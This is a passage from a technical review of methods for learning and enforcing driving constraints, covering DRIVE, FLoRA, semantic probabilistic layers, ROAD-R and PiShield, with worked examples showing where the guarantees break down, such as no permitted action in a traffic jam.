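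The gap requirement is not convex, since the car may be 10 m ahead of the other vehicle or 10 m behind it but not halfway between. Geng and colleagues therefore first solve the problem without the gap. They then draw a straight boundary 10 m from the other car, on the side where the first solution put their own car:

$$n_t\cdot(x_t-x_t^{\text{front}})\ge 10,$$

where $n_t$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from the other car towards that first solution. Every position beyond the boundary is at least 10 m away, so the replacement is safe, but it also excludes many positions that the original rule would allow. They run three rounds of this on the junction and roundabout data.

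With travel time as the objective, the planner's solver found no solution in 6.4% of the junction cases, 19.2% of the roundabout cases and 15.8% of the motorway cases. On the motorway, the boundary runs straight across the road, so the car can never overtake. The solver failures do not involve the learned rule, because the solver formulations in the appendix contain the limits on speed, acceleration and gap but leave out $\phi$.

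All the constraints also have equal rank, which can be dangerous when they conflict. In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026), a driving policy whose only constraint was an acceleration limit hit more pedestrians than the expert it had learned from, because it could not brake hard enough. When the researchers ranked braking for pedestrians above the acceleration limit, the policy hit none.

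### Which violations DRIVE counts

Geng and colleagues trained on one recording from inD, a drone dataset of urban junctions. They tested on a second inD recording, on roundabouts from rounD and on motorways from highD. They compared the convex planner with beam search, which extends the most promising action sequences step by step, and with two reinforcement-learning methods, MDP-ICL and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). The table gives results as percentages, and success is an average over checks on how the car's position and speed change.

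| Method and test data | Success | Speed limit broken | Collision | Learned rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE, inD training recording | 85.54 | 3.92 | 1.18 | 0.00 |
| DRIVE, second inD recording | 85.08 | 5.84 | 3.31 | 0.08 |
| MDP-ICL, second inD recording | 87.81 | 5.25 | 3.28 | 0.06 |
| CPO, second inD recording | 90.09 | 5.61 | 3.45 | 0.08 |
| Beam search, second inD recording | 68.53 | 32.22 | 3.83 | 0.00 |
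| DRIVE, rounD | 84.67 | 3.34 | 4.70 | 0.00 |
| DRIVE, highD | 84.49 | 3.62 | 4.58 | 0.00 |

Geng and colleagues' main claim is a violation rate of 0.0% for the soft constraints, meaning the learned rule. They count a violation at each time step where $\phi>\epsilon$, which is the condition the planner is supposed to prevent, so a zero shows at best that the planner enforced the rule. Beam search also scored 0.00% on the second inD recording while breaking the speed limit nearly a third of the time, so the learned rule evidently permits a good deal of bad driving.

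The other columns count violations of hand-set limits, and these counts are not zero. The collision column may include breaches of the 10 m gap as well as impacts, because the list of constraints gives both the same number. The planner was meant to prevent both. It was also meant to enforce the speed limit, but broke it in 3.3% to 5.8% of time steps. Geng and colleagues write that DRIVE has the lowest average violation rate of the methods they tested, but their table shows lower rates for CPO on the first inD recording (1.64% against 1.81%) and for MDP-ICL on the second (2.86% against 3.08%).

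The paper's verification procedure checks whether $\phi$ is convex, so the "verified evaluation" in the system's full name is not a proof of safety. Convexity helps the solver but has no bearing on whether the rule is right or the trajectory safe. Even the convexity check is doubtful for the trained model. The verification method Geng and colleagues say they adopt needs a closed-form formula, but the model they list is an ordinary neural network with three hidden layers, and nothing in that design makes its output convex.

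Other researchers distinguish violations of the learned constraint from violations of the true one. *ILCL* (2025), on learning temporal rules, defines the violation rate as the share of test runs that break the true constraint, which the researchers know. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026), a robotics study, reports violations of the learned constraint and the results of an independent obstacle check in separate columns.

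### How much a clean test can prove

Suppose a planner passes 3,000 test scenarios without breaking an independent safety rule. If its true probability of a violation is $p$ per scenario, and the scenarios are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%.$$

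Since $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3, the limit for a large number $n$ of clean scenarios is about $3/n$, known as the rule of three. A car that meets 100 such scenarios a day could break the driving rule every ten days on average and still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test. The planner would have to pass three million scenarios to lower the limit to one in a million.

The limit also holds only for scenarios like those in the test, so a test with no failures on dry motorways doesn't limit the failure rate at roundabouts or on ice. It assumes independent trials too, but clips from one stretch of road on one afternoon share the weather, the traffic and often the same vehicles, so 3,000 of them provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials.

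Geng and colleagues stress that the learned rule had a 0.00% violation rate on over 1,000 unseen trajectories. The highD test has 1,047. Even if none of them broke the rule and all were independent, the true share of trajectories that break it could still be about 0.29%. The published figure is weaker evidence than that, because it is a share of time steps rounded to two decimals, so a few violations could still appear as 0.00%.

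### Learning temporal rules that score proposals

*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) uses learned rules to choose among trajectories that other programs generate. In its main experiments, the trajectories come from PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner. According to *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), PDM-Closed produces 15 trajectories by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three lateral positions: the lane centre and one metre to either side.

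FLoRA gives each statement about a trajectory, such as "within the speed limit", a value between −1 and 1. A positive value means true, a negative one means false, and the size expresses confidence. Logical operators then become arithmetic:

$$\begin{aligned}
&A\wedge B=\min(A,B),\qquad A\vee B=\max(A,B),\qquad \neg A=-A,\\
&G\,A=\min_t A_t,\qquad F\,A=\max_t A_t.
\end{aligned}$$

"Always" ($G$) takes the minimum score over the trajectory, and "eventually" ($F$) takes the maximum. With smoothed versions of these operations, gradient descent can tune the whole formula, including thresholds such as the highest comfortable acceleration.

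The structure of the formula is learned as well. The first layers of the network choose for each statement whether to apply "always", "eventually" or neither. The next layer combines every pair of statements with "and" or "or", negating some of them, and the last joins the pairs into a single formula. During training each choice is a weighted mixture of the options. Afterwards, the researchers keep the option with the largest weight and simplify the result into readable rules, one of which is

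$$\neg\text{SpeedLimit}\rightarrow F\,\text{Overtaking}.$$

One rule requires any trajectory that exceeds the speed limit to include overtaking at some point. This is equivalent to "SpeedLimit or eventually Overtaking", so the rule's value is the larger of the values of those two parts. In an invented example, a speeding trajectory has a value of −0.4 for the speed limit. If its overtaking value never rises above −0.7, the rule gives −0.4, which counts against the trajectory. If the car does overtake, with a value of 0.6, the rule gives 0.6, however far above the limit the car is driving. The rule is a fair description of how people drive, but people don't always drive legally.

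Xiong and colleagues omit "until" from the list of operators, arguing that "$A$ until $B$" can be written as $F B\wedge G(A\vee B)$, but that formula is stricter. A car that waits at a red light until it turns green and then drives on satisfies the original, but it violates the substitute if the light turns red again while the car is still moving.

As with the decision-tree rules, the demonstrations contain only good driving, so a formula that is always true fits them perfectly. Xiong and colleagues counter this by steadily tightening the thresholds and biasing the network towards "and" instead of "or". In a car-following test, every learned rule was trivial when they switched off either measure, and none was trivial at their chosen settings. The network can only find relations between statements it already has, so learning still depends on 83 statements that people designed with help from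 a language model.

### Results on nuPlan

The training data came from nuPlan, a collection of real driving from Singapore and three American cities. Xiong and colleagues ran the test in closed-loop simulations, in which the car's choices affect what happens next. The other vehicles replay their recorded movements in one version and react to the car in the other. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort. Val14 is a standard set of nuPlan test scenarios.

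| Scoring method | All scenarios: replay | All scenarios: reactive | Val14: replay | Val14: reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written rules | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FLoRA's learned rules | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The learned rules clearly beat the neural network, but they beat the expert rules by only 0.01 or 0.02. With reactive traffic, the learned rules did better than the expert rules in six of nine scenario types and worse in one, driving near pedestrians and cyclists (0.87 against 0.89).

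A score of 0.93 is not a safety rate, because a composite score can rise while collisions stay the same. The benchmark's designers also noted in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) that their metrics reward conservative driving. Val14 has become fairly easy since then. In 2026, Le Large and colleagues combined PDM-Closed with a learned planner and scored 95.56 (replay) and 94.18 (reactive) out of 100 on it. On interPlan, a set of unusual and highly interactive scenarios, the same system scored 54.10 and PDM-Closed alone scored 41.23.

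In these tests, Xiong and colleagues also give FLoRA the recorded movement of every other vehicle over the next four seconds, which no real car could know. The original PDM-Closed assumes only that other road users keep their current velocity. If the expert rules in the comparison had to use that cruder forecast, better information could account for some of FLoRA's small lead.

### When every proposal is unsafe

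A scoring system chooses

$$\tau^*=\arg\max_{\tau\in P}\ \text{score}(\tau),$$

where $P$ is the set of proposals. Something always has the highest score, even if every score is negative. Suppose a crate falls from a lorry, too close for the car to stop, and the only escape is to swerve 2.5 m to the side. PDM-Closed's proposals stay within a metre of the lane centre, so none of them avoids the crate. The best possible rules could do no more than pick the least bad collision.

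FLoRA's performance depends heavily on its proposals. With the same learned rules, increasing the number of proposals from 3 to 15 raised the replay score from 0.81 to 0.92, a far larger gain than came from replacing the expert's rules with learned ones. Beyond 15, the score barely changed. More proposals can even do harm if the scoring is imperfect, because a larger set contains more bad trajectories that happen to score well. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the proposal sets of six planners and found that the best available trajectory improved, but the one selected by a learned scorer got worse.

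The range of safe trajectories can also be very narrow. In one stopping scene, Rao and colleagues found that moving the requested endpoint 5 cm sideways changed the score from 100 to 0. To address this, they search for new trajectories around the existing proposals and accept one only if two scorers both prefer it. This fixed about half the cases where the original plan had scored zero, but it caused new failures elsewhere, and the overall share of zero scores fell only from 1.63% to 1.13%.

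Designers can instead add a minimum standard and a fallback. The planner in *CoPlanner* (2025) brakes hard if every candidate scores zero for the first part of its path. Le Large and colleagues reject any trajectory that would cause a collision within two seconds, assuming the other vehicles keep their velocity, and make an emergency stop at 8 m/s² if nothing passes. In a benchmark of 1,118 scenarios, this cut at-fault collisions to 16, from 25 for each planner alone. The emergency stop does not have to pass the check, so the car will brake in a straight line even on a bend or with a lorry close behind. By contrast, a planner checked by reachable sets needs a fallback that has been proven safe before the car commits to a trajectory.

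## Semantic probabilistic layers: zero probability for forbidden outputs

A planner can enforce a learned rule by checking trajectories. In 2023, Baert and colleagues considered a more direct approach, imposing the formula on the policy network itself. They cited the semantic probabilistic layer (SPL), which replaces the last layer of a neural network, the one that turns internal numbers into probabilities, and gives every output that breaks a formula a probability of exactly zero.

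For an input $x$ and an output $y$, *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* defines the layer as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,c_K(x,y)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}q(y\mid x)\,c_K(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is the distribution the network would produce without the rule, and $c_K$ is 1 if $x$ and $y$ together satisfy the formula $K$ and 0 if they don't. The normaliser $Z$ is the total probability the network gave to permitted outputs. $K$ describes what is permitted, so if a learned formula $F$ describes forbidden states, $K$ is "not $F$". For a short list of separate actions, the layer's formula is the masking formula given earlier, with $c_K$ in place of $\text{safe}$. The layer is more interesting when the output consists of many yes-or-no decisions.

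Suppose a driving network makes two decisions independently. It accelerates with probability 0.6 and changes lane with probability 0.3. When the gap ahead is short, the rule forbids accelerating without changing lane.

| Accelerate | Change lane | Before | Permitted | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.18 | yes | 0.31 |
| yes | no | 0.42 | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.12 | yes | 0.21 |
| no | no | 0.28 | yes | 0.48 |

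Removing the 0.42 leaves $Z=0.58$, and dividing the other three probabilities by 0.58 gives the last column. If the gap is long, the rule permits all four combinations, so $Z=1$ and the layer leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Independent decisions could not produce that last column. If $p_A$ and $p_L$ are the probabilities of accelerating and of changing lane, independent outputs accelerate without changing lane with probability $p_A(1-p_L)$. This is zero only if the car never accelerates or always changes lane. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a network with independent outputs can satisfy a constraint with certainty only by fixing some outputs at values that guarantee the constraint whatever the other outputs are. An SPL avoids this restriction because it applies the formula to whole combinations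 of outputs.

### How a circuit adds up the permitted outputs

With two decisions, anyone can list the combinations. With $n$ decisions there are $2^n$. One of the 2022 experiments involves the 264 connections between neighbouring squares of a 12×12 grid, which makes more than $10^{79}$ combinations. The SPL therefore compiles the formula into a constraint circuit, a network of sums and products that can be evaluated without listing anything. Writing $A$ for accelerating and $L$ for changing lane, the circuit for the short-gap rule is

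$$c=[\neg A]\,\big([L]+[\neg L]\big)+[A]\,[L],$$

where $[A]$ is 1 if the car accelerates and 0 otherwise. For a permitted combination the result is 1, and for the forbidden one it is 0. Replacing each bracket with the network's probability for it gives the normaliser in one pass:

$$Z=0.4\,(0.3+0.7)+0.6\times 0.3=0.58.$$

This shortcut works only if the circuit has certain structural properties. One is decomposability, which means that the factors of a product never share a variable. The sum over all combinations then splits into separate sums, one for each factor. The product $[A][\neg A]$ is not decomposable because both factors contain $A$. It is 0 for every combination, but replacing its brackets with probabilities would give $0.6\times0.4=0.24$.

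Smoothness means that the terms of a sum all mention the same variables, which is why the circuit contains $[L]+[\neg L]$. This factor looks redundant because it equals 1 whether $L$ is true or false. But when every bracket is set to 1, the circuit should count the three permitted combinations, and without the factor it would count only two.

Determinism means that at most one term of a sum is non-zero for any combination. The short-gap rule can also be read as "don't accelerate, or change lane". A circuit that just adds those two options isn't deterministic. It double-counts changing lane without accelerating, and gives a $Z$ of $0.4+0.3=0.7$. Determinism also makes it possible to find the most probable output in one pass, by taking the largest term of each sum.

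The last property, compatibility, holds between two circuits that split up the variables in the same way. The network's distribution $q$ is also a circuit, and if it is compatible with $c$, a program can multiply the two part by part into one circuit that is still smooth and decomposable. A distribution with independent outputs is compatible with any smooth and decomposable constraint circuit, and so is a weighted mixture of such distributions. The product circuit has size at most about $|q|\times|c|$, and computing $Z$ takes time linear in that circuit's size.

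However, the compiled circuit's size, $|c|$, can be exponentially larger than the formula in the worst case. Compilers often produce much smaller circuits because real constraints contain repeated sub-problems, but the circuit for paths across the 12×12 grid still had a size of $10^{10}$, even though it covered only paths shorter than 29 steps.

Learned driving rules should be much easier to compile. A DNF formula for the forbidden states is an "or" of regions, so its negation is an "and" of clauses that each keep the car out of one region. This negation is in conjunctive normal form, which an SPL needs according to *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026). The formula that Baert and colleagues learned from motorway recordings has only about fifteen clauses over ten features.

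### What the 2022 experiments measured

In the first of three prediction tasks, the network gets a 4×4 grid with a third of its connections missing and has to find the shortest path between two points. In the second, it gets a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and has to predict how that person ranks four others. In the third, it gets terrain images from the computer game Warcraft II and has to mark the minimum-weight route across a 12×12 grid. In the table, "exact" is the percentage of answers that are entirely right and "valid" is the percentage that satisfy the formula.

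| Method | Small grid: exact | Small grid: valid | Sushi: exact | Sushi: valid | Warcraft: exact | Warcraft: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs | 5.6 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| Training penalty | 28.5 | 75.2 | 15.0 | 69.8 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| Penalty with entropy term | 30.1 | 91.6 | 18.2 | 96.0 | – | – |
| SPL | 37.6 | 100 | 20.8 | 100 | 78.2 | 100 |

The 100% figures follow from the definition, so they mainly confirm that the program works. The main finding is the gain in accuracy, particularly the rise from 55.0% to 78.2% on Warcraft. The penalties reduce violations, but by amounts that vary widely between tasks.

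A valid answer can still be wrong. On the small grid, more than 60% of the SPL's answers were valid paths that were not the shortest one. A network can also get most of the details right and still give invalid answers. On Warcraft, 43% of the paths from the network with independent outputs were broken, yet it scored 97.7% on individual connections, slightly above the SPL's 96.3%.

The researchers also tested hierarchical labelling, where the formula requires, for example, that anything labelled "cat" is also labelled "animal". They used 12 datasets from genomics, medical imaging, microalgae and text, with between 56 and 4,130 classes. The competing method, HMCNN, also guarantees consistency, so the comparison was only about accuracy. The SPL predicted the full set of labels correctly more often on 11 of the 12 datasets (58.7% against 48.2% on the microalgae, for example) and roughly tied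 on the other.

None of these is a control task, so the network's output doesn't affect its next input. Every input also has at least one valid output, so the formula never makes $Z$ zero. In driving, each action affects the next input, and there may be no action that satisfies the formula, in which case $Z$ is zero.

### Faster and continuous versions

Size remains the main obstacle. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) allowed each method five seconds per training example, and the SPL timed out on Warcraft maps of both 12×12 and 30×30 squares. The paper described paths as step-by-step walks, unlike the 2022 study, so the timeout on the 12×12 maps doesn't contradict the earlier result.

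Their own layer takes the outputs one at a time in a fixed order. It keeps the network's most probable value if the earlier decisions still permit it. Otherwise, it shifts the probabilities just enough to make the best permitted value the most probable. All its paths were valid on both sizes of map. On the small maps, 78.7% were optimal. On the large ones, 12.1% were, compared with 5.1% for a plain network. The rules still have to be compiled in advance, and the computation this takes grows exponentially with how closely they tie the outputs together.

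The new layer is fast partly because it never sums over the permitted combinations, so its answer can depend on the order in which it decides the outputs. In the driving example, deciding about acceleration first gives "accelerate" (0.6), which then forces a lane change. Deciding about the lane first gives "stay" (0.7), which then rules out accelerating. Both results obey the rule, but they are very different manoeuvres. The SPL's most probable combination is to stay in the lane and not accelerate.

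Konathala and colleagues also tried training a network with the layer and then removing it. On the small maps, 60.5% of the resulting paths were valid, slightly fewer than the 62.5% from a network that had never had the layer, so training with the layer had not taught the network the rule. Adding the layer only after training worked almost as well as using it throughout (78.3% optimal paths against 78.7%). A developer could therefore add such a layer to an existing driving policy, but the rule would not be enforced on any output that bypasses the layer.

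An SPL cannot directly handle continuous quantities such as steering and acceleration. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) extends SPLs to continuous outputs and to any logical combination of linear inequalities. The sum $Z$ becomes an integral over the permitted region. Their program divides the region into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and integrates a polynomial exactly over each one.

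The new layer was tested on aerial recordings of pedestrians, cyclists and cars on the Stanford campus, where the task was to predict a traveller's later positions from five earlier ones. An ordinary network that output a mixture of Gaussians put between 14% and 21% of its probability on places marked as impassable, and up to 70% for some trajectories. The new layer put none there and gave higher probability to where travellers actually went.

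This is still prediction, and it is easier than driving in one important respect, because the buildings on the map don't move, whereas the free space around a car changes continually. The team could therefore prepare the integral once (17 seconds for the largest polynomial on an intricate map) and reuse it for every prediction. The layer also rules out only forbidden positions, so a straight line between two permitted positions can run through a building.

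### Turning a rule about states into a rule about actions

The formulas in these experiments mostly describe what can be true, for example that a cat is an animal or that a path has no gaps. A network's answer that breaks such a rule is wrong, so changing it is an improvement. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies a traffic light as both red and green, where the rule that it can't be both helps correct the mistake.

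A driving rule describes what *ought* to be true, which sometimes differs from what is true. Suppose a network assigns probability 0.9 to the gap ahead being below 18.83 m, and a developer applies a formula to this output that forbids such gaps. The layer sets that probability to zero, and the car drives on as if the road were clear. The formula must therefore constrain only the choice of action and not change the perceived facts.

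But the learned formula does not mention actions. Once the facts about the current state are fixed, $c_K$ has the same value for every action, so the layer changes nothing in a permitted state and gives every action zero probability in a forbidden one. Attached to the policy network this way, the formula cannot steer the car toward one action over another. Making it useful takes three steps, each of which adds assumptions that the SPL's guarantee does not cover.

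First, the learned thresholds have to become true-or-false facts, which depend on one another. The motorway formula compares the gap ahead with 18.83, 26.81 and 29.48 m. Three facts have eight combinations, but only four are possible here, because a gap below one threshold is also below any larger one. If the car works out all three facts from a single measured distance, they always agree, but they are only as accurate as the measurement. With an error of up to a metre, a reading of 19 m could mean a true gap of 18 m, which is below the lowest threshold. Raising that threshold by a metre covers the error but also shrinks the set of permitted actions.

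The facts often come from another neural network. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a common design in which a neural "concept extractor" feeds a reasoning layer. The zero probability for forbidden actions then depends on the extractor, which usually has no guarantee.

In the second step, the software predicts the features that would follow each action and applies $F$ to those features. For a hard guarantee, the indicator $c(s,a)$, like the safety function described earlier, must be 1 only if $F$ is false in every state the car could reach from $s$ by taking $a$.

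The car's own speed is easier to predict than the behaviour of other drivers, and the result can depend on what the designers assume about those drivers. In the earlier motorway example, both vehicles travel at 25 m/s with a gap of 21 m. The table gives the gap one second later, and the only rule considered here is the learned minimum gap of 18.83 m.

| Action | Car ahead keeps its speed | Car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² |
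|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 19.5 m | 15.5 m |
| Hold speed | 21.0 m | 17.0 m |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 22.5 m | 18.5 m |
| Begin a lane change | 21.0 m | 17.0 m |

The lane change takes about four seconds at the learned limit on sideways speed, which is too slow to help. All four actions are permitted under the first forecast, where $Z$ is 1, but none is permitted under the second, where $Z$ is 0. The situation is ordinary in motorway traffic, and the two columns differ only in an assumption about another driver.

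The third step masks the actions with $c(s,a)$. This assumes that enforcement is exact, that at least one action is always permitted, and that checking once a second misses nothing between checks.

This step doesn't need a circuit when there are only four manoeuvres, because the program can evaluate a fifteen-clause formula once for each. Circuits would be useful if the network chose a whole plan at once, since choosing one of four manoeuvres each second for ten seconds gives about a million plans. But the formula would then also have to describe how the car and the traffic move, which would likely make it much harder to compile than the rule alone. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses constraint circuits to restrict which actions an agent explores.

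### A traffic jam leaves no permitted action

Suppose a car has perfect sensors and forecasts and strictly enforces two of the learned motorway rules, which forbid speeds below 20.67 m/s and gaps below 18.83 m. It is travelling at 25 m/s when it comes up behind a queue moving at 5 m/s in every lane, so changing lanes would not help. The car can hold its speed, or accelerate or brake at 3 m/s², and it always takes the most cautious permitted option.

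| Time | Speed | Gap | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m/s | 100 m | accelerate, hold, brake |
| 1 s | 22 m/s | 81.5 m | accelerate, hold |
| 2 s | 22 m/s | 64.5 m | accelerate, hold |
| 3 s | 22 m/s | 47.5 m | accelerate, hold |
| 4 s | 22 m/s | 30.5 m | none |

After the first second, braking again would slow the car to 19 m/s, below the learned minimum, so the mask removes braking. Three seconds later, every remaining option leads to a gap of 15 m or less, so $Z$ is zero while the car is travelling at 79 km/h, 30 m behind a crawling queue. Without the minimum-speed rule, which was meant to make it safer, the car could have kept braking gently from the start and settled about 33 m behind the queue.

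If the car stops, the formula keeps it stopped, even after the jam clears. Every action available to a stationary car leaves it below 20.67 m/s a second later, since reaching that speed in one second would take an acceleration of about twice gravity.

A tailgater has a similar effect, because the learned minimum gap also applies behind the car. Suppose the follower is 15 m away and both vehicles are doing 25 m/s. If the follower holds that speed, accelerating at 3 m/s² for a second opens the gap to only 16.5 m, so the agent violates the formula whatever it does. A training penalty is only unfair in this case, because the agent can't avoid it, but a strict mask disables the policy. Any driver who follows too closely can cause this.

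A program's behaviour at $Z=0$ depends on implementation details that a proof about the formula doesn't cover. The program may divide by zero and fail. Many masks replace the scores of forbidden actions with a large negative number before the softmax. If this gives every action the same score, the softmax makes them all equally probable, and the car picks a manoeuvre at random.

Theoretical work tends to assume that the constraint can be satisfied. Van Krieken and colleagues explicitly assume that at least one outcome satisfies it. The correctness proof by Konathala and colleagues covers only satisfiable constraints, and their compiler flags any that aren't. If such a check ran only once, in advance, the motorway formula would pass, because many states satisfy it. The contradiction appears only when the formula is combined with a particular state and list of actions, so the check would have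 to run again at every step.

### Fallback actions and rule priorities

One obvious response is to designate a fallback action for when $Z$ is zero. Behind the queue, an emergency stop would avoid the crash, though the car would break both learned rules while braking. At 8 m/s², it needs about 18 m to lose its 17 m/s of excess speed, which leaves 12 m to the vehicle in front.

The same fallback is dangerous in front of the tailgater. If the follower brakes just as hard but takes a second to react, it travels 25 m further than the car before stopping, and the gap is only 15 m. A fallback therefore has to be proven safe too, as in planners that use reachable sets. Even then, the designer can promise only that the car obeys the rule while the fallback is not in control.

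Another approach is to keep the car out of states where no permitted action remains. A set of states is control-invariant if, from each of them, some available action keeps the system inside the set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this idea in a "control-invariant layer", which projects the policy's output onto a state-dependent set of permitted controls. But looking ahead cannot reconcile rules that conflict. As long as the car obeys the minimum speed, it gains at least 15.67 m on the queue every second, so no sequence of permitted actions can last more than a few seconds. A planner that looked far enough ahead would only detect the failure earlier, at 100 m instead of 30 m.

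The earlier warning is useful if the system can then drop a rule, and priorities determine which one. Suppose the designer ranks the minimum gap above the minimum speed. If the car checks only one second ahead, it drops the minimum speed when $Z$ reaches zero, which is too late for ordinary braking because stopping at 3 m/s² takes 48 m and the car has only 30.5 m. If it looks far enough ahead, it finds the conflict immediately, drops the minimum speed at 100 m, and keeps the gap throughout. A ranking therefore has to apply to whole manoeuvres, and a mask that checks one action at a time cannot use it properly.

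In practice, a person also has to write the ranking. The learned formula joins its clauses with "or", so driving 1 km/h too slowly counts the same as driving five metres behind a lorry. Demonstrations can show which rule matters more only if the demonstrators sometimes had to choose between two, as in a traffic jam, and a dataset that yields a minimum speed of 74 km/h can't contain many traffic jams. The person writing the ranking might well delete the minimum speed instead, which is quick because the formula is readable. The clause about the vehicle behind should also come out of the mask, because the car can't control another driver under any ranking, though the follower's distance is still a good reason to brake gently.

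## ROAD-R and PiShield: correcting outputs against written requirements

A designer who deletes and ranks learned clauses by hand ends up with something close to a list of written requirements. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, started from such a list. They added 243 requirements to a dataset of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. In every frame, boxes mark the road users and traffic lights, and each box carries some of 41 labels: 10 for the kind of agent, 19 for what it is doing and 12 for where it is. A requirement restricts which labels one box can have. Here are two of them:

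- A traffic light cannot be red and green at once: $\neg\text{Red}\vee\neg\text{Green}$.
- Anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist: $\neg\text{Crossing}\vee\text{Pedestrian}\vee\text{Cyclist}$.

Of the 243 requirements, 214 each forbid a pair of labels, as the traffic-light rule does. Together, the 243 requirements allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations.

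The requirements describe what is possible on a road, so the researchers left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because pedestrians also cross elsewhere. They also dropped any requirement that the video labels ever contradicted. This check cannot catch a false rule that happens to fit the videos, a weakness the learned motorway rules shared. One surviving requirement is that a cyclist cannot brake, although another includes cyclists among the agents that can. (The label's definition mentions lit brake lights, which may be why no annotator gave it to a cyclist.) A third is that a traffic light cannot be red and amber at once, although British lights show both before turning green.

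### What compliance did to accuracy

Giunchiglia and colleagues tested six versions of a video detector, which differ in how they combine information across frames. The detectors had not been given the requirements, and more than 90% of their predictions broke at least one at every confidence threshold tested. All six sometimes labelled a light both red and green.

Most predictions broke about two requirements. A box with no labels breaks exactly two, because it has neither an agent nor a location. Some of the violations, especially at high thresholds, may therefore come from boxes with no labels instead of boxes with contradictory labels.

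The researchers tried a training penalty, which never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a requirement. They also used a solver to correct each prediction afterwards, which guarantees compliance. The table gives results for the highest-scoring detector, using mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and labelling them correctly.

| Version | Score | Always compliant |
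|---|---|---|
| No requirements | 30.78 | no |
| Correction that changes the fewest labels | 30.56 | yes |
| Correction weighted by reliability | 30.78 | yes |
| Training penalty | 31.78 | no |
| Training penalty and weighted correction | 31.81 | yes |

Changing as few labels as possible lowered the score of all six detectors, by 0.16 to 0.40 points. The weighted correction, which prioritizes changing labels that the detector often gets wrong, left scores the same or raised them by up to 0.18. Differences this small mean little, particularly as the researchers report the best of nine thresholds for each method. Making the outputs comply with the requirements therefore barely changed accuracy, and nearly all of the gain came from the penalty.

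### How a shield layer corrects a prediction

*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) is a software package that adds the correction to a network as a "shield layer". The layer repairs a single prediction, whereas a circuit-based output layer calculates probabilities for all the permitted ones. The developer provides a text file with one requirement per line, either a clause about true-or-false labels or a linear inequality about numbers. The layer adjusts the network's outputs to satisfy every requirement, without changing the number of outputs.

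For clauses, the package builds on a method called CCN+, which goes through the labels in a fixed order and adjusts each one to fit those already settled. Suppose a detector gives "red" 0.8 and "green" 0.7, and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. The layer keeps "red" and turns the clause into an upper limit:

$$\text{green}\le 1-\text{red}=0.2.$$

"Green" drops to 0.2, and the contradiction is gone.

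A clause can also raise a score. Suppose the scores are 0.9 for "crossing", 0.3 for "pedestrian" and 0.2 for "cyclist", in that order. The detector predicts that something is crossing, but neither permitted agent reaches 0.5. "Cyclist" comes last, so the layer raises its score to the smaller of 0.9 and $1-0.3$, which is 0.7. The result satisfies the requirement, but it labels the agent a cyclist even though the detector gave "pedestrian" a higher score.

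Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, developed the version for linear inequalities. Once the earlier outputs are fixed, each inequality becomes a lower or an upper limit on the next output $x$. If $\ell$ is the highest lower limit and $u$ the lowest upper limit, the corrected value is

$$\hat x=\min\big(\max(x,\ell),\,u\big).$$

Before its first use, the layer derives any further limits that the requirements imply. For example, if $x_2$ must be at least $x_1$ and at most $x_3$, then $x_1$ cannot exceed $x_3$. The layer enforces this limit before correcting $x_2$, so that $x_2$ always has a permitted value.

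A developer can put the layer inside the network during training, so the network learns from its corrected outputs. On ROAD-R, this raised the average precision from 0.288 to 0.303. The developer can also apply the layer only at inference, which works even if they cannot change the network.

### Correcting an acceleration

Suppose a car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 22 m/s, 20 m apart, and the network chooses an acceleration $a$ for the next second. The learned motorway rules require a speed of at least 20.67 m/s and a gap of at least 18.83 m. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, the rules become

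$$\begin{aligned}
22+a\ge 20.67 &\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a\ge -1.33,\\
20-\tfrac{1}{2}a\ge 18.83 &\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a\le 2.34.
\end{aligned}$$

The layer reduces a command of 3 m/s² to 2.34, leaves a command of 1 unchanged, and changes a command of −3 to −1.33. If the network was braking for a lorry stopped further ahead, the layer has removed more than half of the braking.

These limits change with the speed and the gap, so the layer needs both numbers. If they are listed as outputs, however, the layer can adjust them too. If the real gap is 15 m, the minimum speed still requires $a\ge-1.33$, but the minimum gap now requires $a\le-7.66$, so no acceleration satisfies both. A layer that settles the speed first, then the gap, then the acceleration will raise the value for the gap to 18.17 m and command an acceleration of −1.33. These values satisfy both rules, but the car is still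 15 m from the vehicle in front.

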